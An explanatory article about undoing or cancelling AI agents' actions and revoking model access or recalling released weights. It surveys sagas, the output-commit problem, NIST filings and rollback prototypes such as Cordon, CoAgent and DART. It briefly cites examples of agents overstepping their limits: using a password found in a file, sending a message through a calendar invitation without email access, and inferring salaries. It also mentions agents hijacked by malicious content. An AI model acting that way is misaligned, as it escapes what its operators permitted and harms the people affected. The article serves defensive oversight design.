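# Reversing or cancelling unauthorised actions by AI systems and model access

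## What it means to take back an action, access or weights

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence may later want to undo an agent's actions, withdraw access to a model, or take back a model's weights. Agents are AI systems that act for a company or a user through tools such as file editors, online services and payment accounts. Customers use hosted models over a network, and the provider controls the computers that run them. Access sometimes includes fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a model behaves. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Some developers release them, and anyone who has them can run the model without asking anyone. Agents can take the wrong action, and access or weights can reach the wrong person, but how much of the damage can be reversed differs greatly between the three.

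Suppose a shop's AI support agent, while clearing out dormant accounts, deletes the record of a customer who still buys there every week. If the shop's software holds each deletion for ten minutes, an employee who notices in time can stop it. Stopping an action before it takes effect is *cancellation*, and the ten minutes are the cancellation window. After that the shop needs *restoration*, which puts the earlier state back exactly and requires more than having a backup. An administrator may attempt it by *rollback*, returning the whole database to an earlier recorded state, or checkpoint, but this loses whatever other staff have entered since. Now suppose the deletion also triggered an automatic email telling the customer that her account was closed. The email is an *external effect*, a consequence outside the system that runs the agent, and restoring the database does not remove it from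 her inbox. The shop can still offer *compensation*, a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing it, such as an apology or a refund.

Compensation is much older than AI agents. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, traces it to the "saga" pattern that the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga runs a long transaction as a series of steps, each with a counterpart that makes up for it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts the actions of agents that click through ordinary software in a similar way. Ticking a box on an unsent form is reversible. A wrong notification is compensable, because the agent can send a cancellation message. Deleting an account's archives or completing a financial settlement is irreversible.

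Ending someone's access is called *revocation*, and trying to take back weights that have been released is called *recall*. If a provider's staff switch on fine-tuning for a customer they had meant to refuse, and notice two days later, they can revoke the customer's permission from that moment on. Revocation doesn't undo what happened in those two days, when the customer trained a variant of the model and saved its outputs. If an engineer uploads a weights file to a public page by mistake and takes the page down within the hour, every copy that strangers downloaded in that hour still runs. Trying to get those copies back, or to disable them, is a recall. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to its provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use, so a failed attempt still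 counts as a recall under the Act.

None of these remedies can replace another. Reverting a local file does not retract a software release, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, and cancelling an agent's call to a tool does not remove data that somebody has already copied. Knowing that an agent has permission to use a tool is also not enough to know whether a mistake with it can be repaired. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes reversibility labels for 536 tools that agents can call and compares them with the tools' existing annotations. The two disagreed for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. This does not show that the toolmakers were wrong, because the labels are drafts and matched only 75 of the 148 ratings that an AI-assisted reviewer approved. It does suggest that people will often disagree about how far a mistake with the same tool can be put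 right.

### Mistaken and unauthorised use

The shop's agent had permission to delete records but deleted the wrong one, so its action was *mistaken*, meaning permitted but wrong. If it had entered the payroll system with a password it found in a file, the action would have been *unauthorised*, because nobody had permitted it. The fine-tuning customer's access was also mistaken rather than unauthorised, because the provider had switched the feature on. Fine-tuning the same model with a stolen account key would be unauthorised.

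Security rules mostly have the unauthorised kind in mind. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, made this complaint in a filing to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with three examples:

- A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The agent deletes both sets, when the user meant only the emails that belonged to both.
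- An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent with no access to the personnel system works out people's salaries from budget documents and offer letters.

The US federal definition of a security incident covers events "without lawful authority", and Anthropic argues that cases like the calendar one do not fit it, because the user granted access to the calendar and the agent used it. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a round-up of the filings by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), reports that Microsoft raised the same objection. Both companies sell agents and have a stake in how regulators classify their failures, but the gap in the definition looks real. Even so, the line between authorised and unauthorised actions can be thin. In the calendar case, whoever withheld email access presumably did not want the agent to send messages,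 and the act was allowed only under a literal reading of the permissions.

Whether an action counts as unauthorised helps settle who can order its reversal. American payments law has gone furthest in working this out. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that under Regulation E, the rule that protects consumers in electronic transfers, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority. A thief who uses a stolen account number plainly lacks that authority. But according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, the law presumes that a consumer who gave a shopping agent her credentials authorised its payments, even those outside the scope she had in mind. Unless she had already told the bank that she was withdrawing the agent's permission, or the bank broke its own security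 procedures, her dispute is with the company behind the agent, which is where Goodwin expects the serious legal risk to lie.

She may also be able to argue that the payment was incorrect. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) notes that the "errors" for which a bank can be liable include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. But it is far from clear that a payment counts as incorrect when the bank did exactly what the agent requested. CBA, an association of American banks, says it is uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents' payments. CBA is not neutral, because its members would have to pay under a reading generous to customers, but the law firms' accounts also suggest that the rules are uncertain here.

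Outside payments, the pattern is similar but less consistent. When a use was unauthorised, the injured party can often bypass whoever acted and appeal to a bank, a platform or a court. When it was authorised but mistaken, whoever granted the permission usually decides what to do, within the limits of the contract. The shop can restore its own database without proving anything to anyone. The model provider should have a clause that lets it withdraw fine-tuning from a customer who has done nothing wrong. The customer whose record vanished never delegated anything to an agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that people in her position need a way to challenge an action without going through an employee's agent console, starting from an identifier attached to the action.

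### Custody

Even a party with the right to order a reversal can take back only what it still controls or can compel others to give up. *Custody* is control over an effect, an asset or a model.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, ran into the problem while building a prototype runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions, with an undo function. Undo is feasible with full administrator access to a file system or database, but an email service like Gmail grants no such access. One workaround they propose is for the runtime to copy an email before the agent deletes it, so that the email can be restored. A sent email can't be recalled once the service's unsend period has passed, so they propose limiting the possible damage in advance, for example by letting the agent read mail but not send it.

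Custody also explains how *Task-State Governance* can list completed settlements among irreversible actions even though banks regularly void fraudulent payments. The bank controls the ledger and the agent doesn't, so the bank can reverse a payment that is final for the agent. Calling an action "irreversible" therefore means little without saying who cannot reverse it.

Whether a developer can take back a model depends mostly on where its weights are. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) explain that a developer who finds that a deployed model is dangerous can block users, cap the number of requests, filter outputs, withdraw particular fine-tuned versions or shut the model down. All of these measures depend on the developer still running the model. For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, they call such restrictions "largely unenforceable". They also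 advise developers to be careful with partners who hold weights, and to agree with customers beforehand that access may be restricted.

| | Who holds it | What someone can reverse | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | The operator holds the agent's own files and memory; banks, mail services and recipients hold the external effects | Actions still in a cancellation window; changes to files with a saved earlier state; payments, if the bank agrees or the law obliges it | Messages people have read, data they have copied, physical harm |
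| Hosted models | The provider | Any customer's future access, or the whole service | Outputs that customers saved, and whatever they did with them |
| Fine-tuned variants | The provider, if the variant never left its computers; otherwise the customer as well | Use of the variant on the provider's service | Exported copies, and other models or agents that built on the variant |
| Released weights | Everyone who downloaded them | The official download page | Private copies and their modified descendants |

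A provider can often delete a fine-tuned variant in seconds, particularly if the fine-tune is an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. But other components may already have inherited from the variant. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, treats removing an unsafe adapter as only a partial rollback unless the inherited adapters, stored results and downstream agents also pass tests afterwards. Even then, the rollback covers only the descendants that someone has found.

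### The proposal for rollback infrastructure

If the holder of an effect decides whether anyone can reverse it, improving the agent can only help so much. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) start from roughly this idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They want shared systems and protocols outside the agents, just as road safety depends on traffic lights as well as driver training. One component is rollback infrastructure, which consists of mechanisms that void or undo an agent's actions and interfaces through which people can perform or request the undoing. They use "rollback" broadly, to cover voiding a payment and removing a post as well as returning a machine to a saved state. Their example of the last is the runtime by Patil and colleagues.

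Their most basic reason is that a standard way to undo the results would protect users when agents malfunction or attackers hijack them. One of their examples, an agent that leaks sensitive information, is a poor one because whoever received the data keeps it. They also worry that a malicious text or image can take over one agent and make it pass the same content on to others. The administrators of a messaging channel could slow the spread by unsending that content. The most interesting reason is that reversal would make possible some transactions that neither side would otherwise risk. For example, two people might let their agents trade with each other on condition that the deal is undone if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other past its safeguards.

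Chan and colleagues point to existing ways of reversing actions: banks void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies take down content. They find that users lack easy access to these mechanisms, that there isn't enough capacity for a large rise in requests if hijacking becomes common, and that many other fields have no equivalent.

Chan and colleagues expect resistance from the people who would have to do the undoing. Merchants cannot forecast demand if they don't know how many orders will be reversed, and examining each request takes human or computer time. If the benefits still outweigh these drawbacks, they see a case for government intervention, and cite the US law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. They also say that rollbacks are immediately useful even if few actors adopt them, unlike identity schemes for agents, which need other parties to recognise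 them. This seems right for a company's internal records, but it is much less convincing for payments and messages, where a reluctant merchant or mail service would have to adopt the system.

Their other worry is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Users who can reverse anything have less reason to watch their agents, and developers have less reason to build good oversight tools, while whoever operates the rollbacks bears the resulting losses. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance, perhaps by limiting rollbacks to users who pay a premium or bear part of each loss through a deductible or co-payment. A deductible would probably do more to encourage care, since a flat premium costs careless and careful users the same. The researchers also ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on how reliable the agent has been.

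Patil and colleagues had presented the same effect as the main reason to want undo. They argue that checking a result afterwards is much easier than checking a proposed action beforehand, so a dependable undo lets people supervise less, which makes autonomous agents practical. Neither paper measures how users behave once they have an undo button, so the size of the hazard is an open question. Supervision can also lapse without undo. Anthropic's filing describes consent fatigue, in which people who face hundreds of approval requests in a session start clicking through them. If people already supervise this way, undo may reduce vigilance less than Chan and colleagues fear.

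The danger is greatest when users relax about actions that nobody can actually reverse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes basing the review before an action on how hard its effects would be to repair, and Anthropic suggests that agents pause before steps such as deleting a live database or emailing a large mailing list. Anthropic adds that no current method of flagging such steps is fully reliable, partly because the consequences often depend on circumstances the model cannot see.

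A year after the proposal, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked companies and researchers how far "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of agents' unwanted actions had progressed in practice. This was one of nine questions that respondents with limited time were asked to answer first. Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 substantive replies and list runtime monitoring with rollback among the most common concrete requests. According to their index, OpenAI's filing addressed the question about undoing actions and Anthropic's did not.

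*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found some rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. These 27 include work on correcting an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world such as a payment or a deletion, so even fewer address undoing outside effects.

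## What theory says can and cannot be undone

Most of the theory about undoing AI agents' actions borrows from research on databases and distributed computing that began decades before anyone built such agents. The theory works well for records that one party controls, but much less well once other people have seen, used or copied something.

### Exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for putting an earlier state back exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The party doing the restoring must already have the authority to write it back, without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold:

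- An agent overwrites a shop's internal price list, and the software keeps no earlier versions. The shop owns the file and no customer has seen it, but nobody knows what the old prices were. A log entry reading "price list updated" doesn't help.
- An agent transfers a spreadsheet to the wrong employee. The log names the previous owner and nobody outside the firm has opened the file, but only the new owner can transfer it back, and she is on holiday.
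- An agent lists a £900 laptop on the shop's website at £90. The shop knows the old price and can put it back in seconds, but four customers have already ordered.

The third requirement is the hardest to apply. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar usually alerts everyone invited, so on a literal reading very little that happens in shared software could be restored exactly. Waghmare and Sufi therefore ignore incidental notifications when they rate a tool. But if the agent meant to deliver content to outsiders, they rate the action irreversible even when someone can delete the message afterwards. They admit that a reviewer who counts every notification will reach stricter ratings. The convention seems workable, but it depends heavily on what counts as "incidental". An alert that contains a meeting's confidential title reveals it to the guests, whatever the agent intended.

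### The output-commit problem

A system that keeps perfect records of itself still has trouble undoing what it has already sent out. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes the standard set-up. Several running programs exchange messages, each saves a checkpoint from time to time, and a program that crashes restarts from its last checkpoint.

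Suppose program A sends an order to program B, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint it took before sending. B now holds an order that A has no record of sending. To make the two agree, B must also go back to a point before the order arrived, and so must any program that B has written to since. If the programs save their checkpoints independently, the rollbacks can continue until every program is back at the start and all the work is lost. Researchers call this the domino effect. Programs can avoid it by coordinating their checkpoints. The same reasoning would apply to a group of agents that pass work to each other.

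Coordination does not help with a customer or a printer, because neither can roll back. Elnozahy and colleagues give the example of a cash machine, which cannot recover money it has dispensed. If the machine pays out £100 and crashes before saving the withdrawal, it restarts with a balance that is £100 too high. So before it releases the notes, it must ensure it can return to the state in which it decided to pay, whatever fails later. Solving this *output-commit problem* delays the output, because the system must first save either its state or a log from which it can reconstruct that state.

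A program can be replayed from a log only if the log includes every event that could have turned out differently. This makes AI agents harder to replay, because language models usually generate text partly at random. An agent that repeats a task from the same starting point may well do something else unless the software running it saved the model's original outputs.

The more serious limitation is that Elnozahy and colleagues consider only programs that fail by stopping, not those that carry on and do the wrong thing. Solving the output-commit problem ensures that the cash machine keeps a record of the payment, but not that the payment is correct. If an agent emails the wrong customer, the same precautions produce an accurate record of the mistake. Preventing the harm would require holding the email until a person or another program had checked it.

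### Sagas

An ordinary database transaction takes effect completely or not at all. That suits a transaction lasting a few milliseconds, but a long one ties up parts of the database and makes other transactions wait. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a saga, a series of steps, T1 to Tn, that other transactions can run between. The database guarantees that either all the steps finish or compensating transactions make up for the steps that did.

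If T4 fails after the first three steps have taken effect, the full sequence is:

T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

Here C3 is the compensation for T3, and so on. The compensations run in reverse because later steps may depend on earlier ones. A travel agent who booked a flight and then a hotel to match it would normally cancel the hotel first.

arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page for software architects, adds a useful distinction. At some point a saga reaches a pivot, the step after which it must go forward. The steps before the pivot need compensations, while the steps after it must be of a kind that will eventually succeed if the system keeps trying. This suggests putting an action that nobody can undo as late as possible, once everything that might fail has already succeeded.

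The scheme also assumes that the compensations work. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, formalised the rules of sagas, and one rule linking a saga to its compensations requires one transaction to commit if another aborts. This is reasonable within a single database, but an agent's compensations often go through other companies' services, which may be offline or refuse. The agent can try again, preferably with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once, but retrying can't make a payment company accept the request.

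Sagas avoid making everyone wait, but they expose unfinished work. Each step is visible as soon as it takes effect, so other people may read or rely on it before the saga fails. For this reason, arc42 stresses that a failed saga is compensated rather than rolled back. The audit records remain, and compensation cannot erase what people have already observed.

How much compensation can achieve depends on how broadly it is defined. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) covers everything from plain undo to special-purpose actions designed for one application. The database researcher Gray (1981) used a broader definition that included legal redress, under which almost any mistake would be compensable if someone could afford legal action. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the theory, found many competing formalisms and no accepted standard. A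 toolmaker can therefore label an action "compensable" without making clear what the injured party would get.

### A worked example

A shop's agent mixes up two customers while processing returned parcels. At 10:00 it marks the wrong woman's order as returned, refunds £80 to her card and emails her to confirm. At 11:00 a colleague adds her new delivery address to the same record. At noon somebody notices that the parcel came from another customer.

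All three transactions in this saga succeeded, so the guarantee that Garcia-Molina and Salem describe is already satisfied and nothing triggers the compensating transactions. A person has to notice the mistake and start them, and by then the colleague has already been working.

| Step | Compensation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| T3: email the customer | C3: send a correction | She has read the first email and may have relied on it |
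| T2: refund £80 | C2: cancel the refund if it is still pending, otherwise ask her to pay it back | The payment company may be too late, and she may refuse |
| T1: mark the order as returned | C1: change the record back | The colleague's new address may disappear |

The refund fails the second requirement for exact restoration, because the shop has no authority to take money out of the customer's account. The email fails the third. The shop can restore the record exactly, because it has a copy from 9:59, it may write to its own database, and no outsider has seen the change. But if an employee writes the whole copy back, this also erases the customer's new address, and her next order goes to her old flat.

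It is safer to change only the order status, and only if it still has the value the agent gave it. This keeps the address. But if the colleague has also edited the status, or has told the warehouse to expect a parcel, the software can't determine which version the shop wants and should leave the decision to a person. Waghmare and Sufi, who reproduced this kind of loss in tests with files and databases, conclude that a recovery test should check that the mistake has gone and that legitimate later work has survived. Their three requirements cover only the return to the earlier state, so a shop can satisfy all of them and still do damage.

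These three actions also can't be called mostly reversible just because one is easy to repair. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each step from 0 to 1 by how reversible it is, and gives a sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the edit scores 1, the refund 0.7 and the email 0 (invented numbers), the sequence scores 0. The paper's software blocks an action if the score is below 0.8.

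This is a sensible way to stop a good backup from masking an unrecoverable email, but it ignores how much the email matters. A mistaken thank-you note gets the same zero as a leaked medical record. Caution also lowered some task scores when Kang and colleagues tested the method on simulated customer-service tasks. Average scores improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type, and the largest falls were for two of the stronger models on retail tasks. Those scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they don't show whether the method prevents enough harm to justify the lower scores.

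### The agent's context and the world

Undoing the shop's mistake also involves the agent's context, which still refers to the wrong customer. The context is the instructions, reasoning and tool results that the model is working from. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes it from the state of the world. The software that runs the agent can always cut the context back to an earlier point, because it is only data, but the state of the world can be rolled back only in part.

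The theory concerns users who change their instructions halfway through a task. It then works out what each earlier action costs if it conflicts with the new instructions:

- An action that only read something costs nothing.
- A reversible action costs whatever it takes to run its exact inverse.
- A compensable action always has some positive cost.
- An irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the new instructions in full.

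A cleverer model or a better plan cannot lower the last two costs once the agent has acted. Different tools can help, such as services that offer a proper way to cancel, or workflows that postpone irreversible steps.

The proof follows directly from the definitions of the four kinds of action, so the result depends on sorting actions correctly, which is harder than it looks. An action counts as reversible if running it and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. In the shop, however, a colleague edits the customer's record after the agent's edit and before its inverse runs, and the definition doesn't cover that sequence. If the inverse changes only the order status and the colleague changed only the address, the record ends up as if only the colleague had edited it. If the inverse writes back the whole record, the colleague's edit is lost. Whether the agent's edit is reversible therefore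 depends on what other people do afterwards, which a label fixed in advance cannot reflect.

*Revisable by Design* also offers a rule for how far back to go. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, then undoes or compensates for everything it did from that action onwards. Suppose the customer really had returned her parcel, but the manager now wants her to have store credit instead of a card refund. The agent would keep its edit to the record, reverse the refund and correct the email. Under assumptions that include a larger penalty for going further back, returning to this point incurs the smallest penalty.

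But the rule considers only a single cut, so if the agent had also answered an unrelated question about opening hours after making the refund, it would have to compensate for that answer too. Cutting back the context is also risky because an agent that no longer has any trace of the first email may send it again. The algorithm tries to prevent this by giving the agent the current state of the world when it plans its next steps, which works as long as somebody has recorded the email in that state.

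### When going back is valid

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at tasks in which one part failed and the agent aims to repeat only that part. In its example, a scheduling assistant first checks three people's calendars and lists possible times, then picks one and sends the invitations. The calendar data turns out to have been out of date. The software can roll back the first part and run it again, but the new list may not include the time on the invitations, which are already in everybody's calendar.

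So it isn't enough that the software permits a rollback. Yang and colleagues set four conditions for a point to which a failed subtask can validly return:

- *Decidable*: the software can tell exactly which occurrence of which subtask the point belongs to. An agent that books three hotels must know which booking failed.
- *Closed*: the subtask had reached a complete handoff at that point, and wasn't halfway through a choice.
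- *Separable*: restarting there repeats only the failed subtask and not unrelated earlier work.
- *Controllable*: the policy on outside effects allows going back past that point.

Before it restores anything, DART also checks whether a later subtask has already used the failed one's output and committed its own work. If so, as with the invitations, DART reruns the whole task instead of rolling back only the failed part.

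Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks, focusing on cases where the agent had already committed some of its work. Restarting the failed subtask from its beginning failed in all of these cases. DART recovered in all of them, usually by restarting from a later point inside the subtask. In the scheduling cases it typically repeated one action, while a full rerun repeated 29. The checkpoint system of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, failed in the corresponding scheduling case but worked for navigation. In a separate audit of 47 attempted recoveries, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and the researchers judged none of the 35 unsafe.

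These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. People had reviewed the possible return points and the policy on effects beforehand. Every failure also produced a sign that the software could detect, such as an error message or a timeout, but the shop's agent produced no error. DART tracks only which of its own subtasks used which outputs, so it would not detect that a colleague had read the customer's record and telephoned the warehouse.

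Yang and colleagues describe rerunning the whole task as always safe, though wasteful. This holds for the agent's internal consistency but is doubtful for the people the agent has contacted. Unless somebody withdraws the first invitations, a full rerun leaves the three participants with two meetings.

### Copies

Copies make restoration possible. If a company keeps three backups, and each has an independent 10% chance of being unreadable, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. But copies also make a leaked file harder to take back, because the attempt fails if even one survives. Waghmare and Sufi allow a company to lower a tool's rating if it has a reliable backup, but never for a disclosure, since a backup doesn't change what other people now have.

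Revoking access to a model stops further use only if that use requires something the revoker controls. A provider can cut off a customer of its hosted model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them unless a court or the police intervenes. Weights that need a fresh key from the developer to run would fall in between, as long as the holder couldn't remove the lock.

When the revoker controls nothing that the holders need, it has to get rid of the copies themselves. As an illustration, suppose there are 1,000 copies of a file and each is deleted with probability 0.99, independently of the others. This would be a remarkably successful recall. The chance that no copy survives is

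0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000, and on average ten copies remain. To have even a 50% chance of removing them all, the recall would need to succeed with each copy 99.93% of the time.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which real copies are unlikely to satisfy. Suppose the 1,000 copies sit on ten hosting services, and each service independently has a 0.99 probability of deleting all its copies and otherwise deletes none. The chance of complete success is then 0.99^10, or about 90%. If a single decision covers every copy, the chance is 99%. So a recall is much more likely to succeed while the copies are still in a few places whose owners cooperate.

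Dependence can also lower the chance of a complete recall. If 990 holders always comply and ten always refuse, the average deletion rate is still 99%, but the chance of a complete recall is zero. This seems closer to what would happen with a dangerous model, because the people who most want to misuse it have the most reason to keep it. Nearly all holders could then delete their copies while everyone who intends to misuse the model keeps one.

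All these calculations also assume the number of copies is fixed and known. In practice, one remaining holder can upload the file again and replace every copy the recall removed. The developer may not know how many copies there were, and usually can't verify that someone who promised to delete a file has done so.

Partial deletion can still be worth the effort. If the harm grows with the number of users, as it might when people casually use a model to produce spam, removing 99% of the copies and making the rest harder to find could prevent most of it. But deleting everyone else's copies does little to reduce harm that comes from one capable group having the weights.

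## Designs that hold an action in custody until the time to cancel has passed

Several designs put a delay between an agent's decision and its effect, so that an email or payment can be cancelled before it goes out rather than recovered afterwards. They differ mainly in what ends the delay, which may be a software check, the progress of other agents, a person's approval or a timer.

### Checking a whole task before releasing it

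Most safeguards look at one tool call at a time. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a task in which this isn't enough. An agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key (a password that programs use), summarises the errors, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to colleagues on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step is routine, but the summary may carry the key into the chat. Their research prototype treats the whole task as a single transaction:

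1. Cordon intercepts each tool call once the agent has filled in the details but before anything happens.
2. It makes changes to files in *shadow state*, a separate view of the workspace. The agent sees its own edits when it reads the files again, but nobody else does.
3. It puts messages, network requests and other outgoing effects in an *outbox*, each with its destination, its content and an idempotency key.
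4. Whenever the agent uses one result to produce another, Cordon records the link. A summary stays linked to the log it came from, even if it no longer contains the key word for word.
5. Cordon then validates the edits, pending effects, links and permissions together. One rule forbids sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised destination, and another blocks deletions above a set number of files.
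6. If the task passes, Cordon commits it, which means copying the edits into the real workspace and releasing the outbox. If it fails, Cordon aborts it and discards both.

An effect that needs a person's approval stays in the outbox until that person approves it. The approval covers only that action and that destination, and it lasts for a limited time.

The older solution to the output-commit problem was to save a record before releasing any output. Cordon adds a check on whether the output should go out. But the cancellation window closes as soon as the check succeeds. If a shop's agent addresses a harmless message to the wrong customer and no rule covers the mistake, Cordon sends it. After that, it can only keep a record for auditors or whoever arranges compensation. Cordon also covers only the tools that go through it. If a plug-in can't declare its effects, Cordon either blocks it or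 records that it has lost control of the outcome.

Chen and colleagues tested the Cordon prototype on 45 risky workflows in areas such as coding, office work and customer support. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Cordon intercepted all 45 effects before they were committed, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the effect had happened.

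This comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers built the 45 workflows themselves, by pairing each of nine kinds of existing defence with each of five kinds of risk that their design addresses. They also wrote the adapters that stood in for the existing defences, so 14 out of 45 is a total across nine stand-ins, not the score of any real product. The rules that Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation. The test does show that the mechanism works on harms its designers anticipated. It can't be used to estimate the miss rate in real use, because the workflows weren't a random sample of risky tasks. If they had been, 45 successes out of 45 would put that rate below about 6% with 95% confidence.

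Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back, over 15 trials that used five scripted failures and no language model. The changes had never reached the real workspace, so this is the time it takes to discard a draft, not to recall a sent message. The completeness of the rollback is more impressive than its speed, because all 15 trials could resume their task afterwards. Restoring the files with Git, the standard version-control program, left a median of 73 differences, and none of the trials could resume. With a more thorough Git clean-up, 12 of the 15 could resume, and the clean-up failed where the agent had changed file permissions.

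Holding effects back did not seem to hurt performance on harmless work. The agent scored 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, and 100% either way on part of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. On the risky workflows, the average task took 26 seconds without Cordon and 31 seconds with it when every request for approval succeeded. The 31 seconds include the wait for approval, so the answers must have come much faster than most office workers would give them.

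### Preparing the undo before acting

Shadow state only works for things that software can copy. An engineer repairing a live cluster, a group of machines that is serving customers, has to see each change take effect before deciding on the next. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, study several agents that change such a system at the same time. They let changes through immediately, but require every tool that makes one to have three phases:

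- *Prepare* saves whatever an undo would need. Before an agent deletes a database, this phase copies its structure and contents.
- *Execute* makes the change.
- *Reverse* is a script that restores the earlier state. CoAgent can run it at any time until the agent commits its work, when the saved material disappears.

Nobody can write a reverse phase for an external email or a payment, so CoAgent marks the tools for these as unrecoverable and holds them back. It puts the agents in a fixed order at the start, and refuses an agent's email until every agent earlier in the order has committed. If the first agent is correcting a price list and the second is emailing quotes to customers, the second has to wait for the first to finish, so it can't quote a price that the first is about to change. But this hold gives nobody time to object to the email itself. Whichever agent is first in the order has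 no one to wait for, so it could email every customer straight away.

In tests on ten pairs of conflicting tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, but was correct about 5% less often. In the failed trials, an agent received notice of a relevant change and misjudged whether it mattered. In a separate run on 71 cluster-management tasks, a tool-building agent produced 12 tools for making changes, each with a working reverse phase. This result is encouraging for systems that the operator controls, but there's no reason to expect the same of outside services.

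Other designs leave the decision to a person. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes that a payment should wait for its owner's approval if it fails any of eight checks, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients. The paper sets out hypotheses and a plan for testing them. The payment is not made while the owner ignores the request, whereas with a timed window it goes through unless she objects. A timed window is more practical for an agent that makes hundreds of payments a day, but it only helps if the owner notices a bad payment in time.

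### Reversible tokens

Some of the most detailed proposals for timed windows concern blockchains, shared ledgers on which a posted payment is normally final. In May 2022, the community behind the JUNO blockchain lost tokens worth $36 million by approving their transfer to an address that contained a typo. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) proposes reversible versions of the two main token standards on Ethereum, a large blockchain. ERC-20 covers interchangeable tokens, such as digital dollars, and ERC-721 covers unique ones.

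The sender of a reversible token has a short dispute window, which they set at four days for illustration. A dispute then goes through these stages:

1. The sender posts a request to freeze the payment, with evidence and a deposit.
2. A randomly selected panel of perhaps 12 judges decides on the request, ideally within a day or two.
3. If they accept it, the tokens stay frozen while both sides present their evidence. This trial may take weeks or months.
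4. The judges either return the tokens or lift the freeze.

The four days limit the time to obtain a freeze, not the time to decide the case. The program that keeps the token balances checks the date itself, so even corrupt judges can't freeze an older payment and reverse it. It makes this check when the judges order the freeze, not when the sender asks for it, so a sender who notices a mistake on day three may be too late if the judges take two days.

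The recipient may have passed the tokens on by the time the judges act, so the program keeps a list of recent transfers to trace them. It starts with the first recipient's account and freezes as many of the recently received tokens as it can. If that isn't enough, it moves on to the accounts that recipient has paid since the disputed transfer, starting with the latest payment, and continues down the chain. If a thief takes 100 tokens, keeps 50 and sends 25 to each of two other accounts, the program freezes 50, 25 and 25. It does this in a single operation, so nobody can move tokens halfway through.

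Wang and colleagues prove that this method freezes exactly the disputed amount if nobody has destroyed tokens in the meantime and there are no earlier freezes. But it can be hard on individual recipients. Suppose an account with 10 tokens of its own receives 10 stolen ones, then pays 10 to Anna and later 10 to Ben. The program freezes all of Ben's tokens and none of Anna's. The researchers reply that nobody can determine which of the two received the stolen tokens, and that dividing the freeze equally would sometimes recover too little. This defence is reasonable, but Ben may have sold something to the account in good faith. An honest buyer of a stolen ERC-721 token also loses it if the original owner wins.

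The design would still fail if thieves could easily swap stolen tokens for something that can't be taken back. Suppose a thief offers Bob stolen tokens in exchange for ether, Ethereum's own currency. If Bob accepts and the judges later take the tokens back, he has lost his ether for good. So he has a strong reason to accept only tokens that the other person received more than four days ago, or to hold back his ether until four days have passed. The design doesn't forbid Bob from taking the risk, so only his caution stops the thief from cashing out during that time. The same caution would presumably lead a shop to wait four days before posting a laptop.

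Swaps between two reversible tokens don't need this delay, because if the judges reverse one half, the person who loses out can ask them to reverse the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that "reversibility is viral", meaning that once a few important tokens are reversible, others will become reversible too, so that swaps avoid the delay. But traders could just as well avoid it by not using reversible tokens.

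### Paying to skip the wait

A year later, the same researchers seemed less confident. *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), written with a fourth author, predicted that many automated exchanges and lenders would refuse recently received reversible tokens, because these services can't cope with assets that suddenly disappear. Recipients would then have to wait out the reversal window, now 24 hours, before using the tokens on those services.

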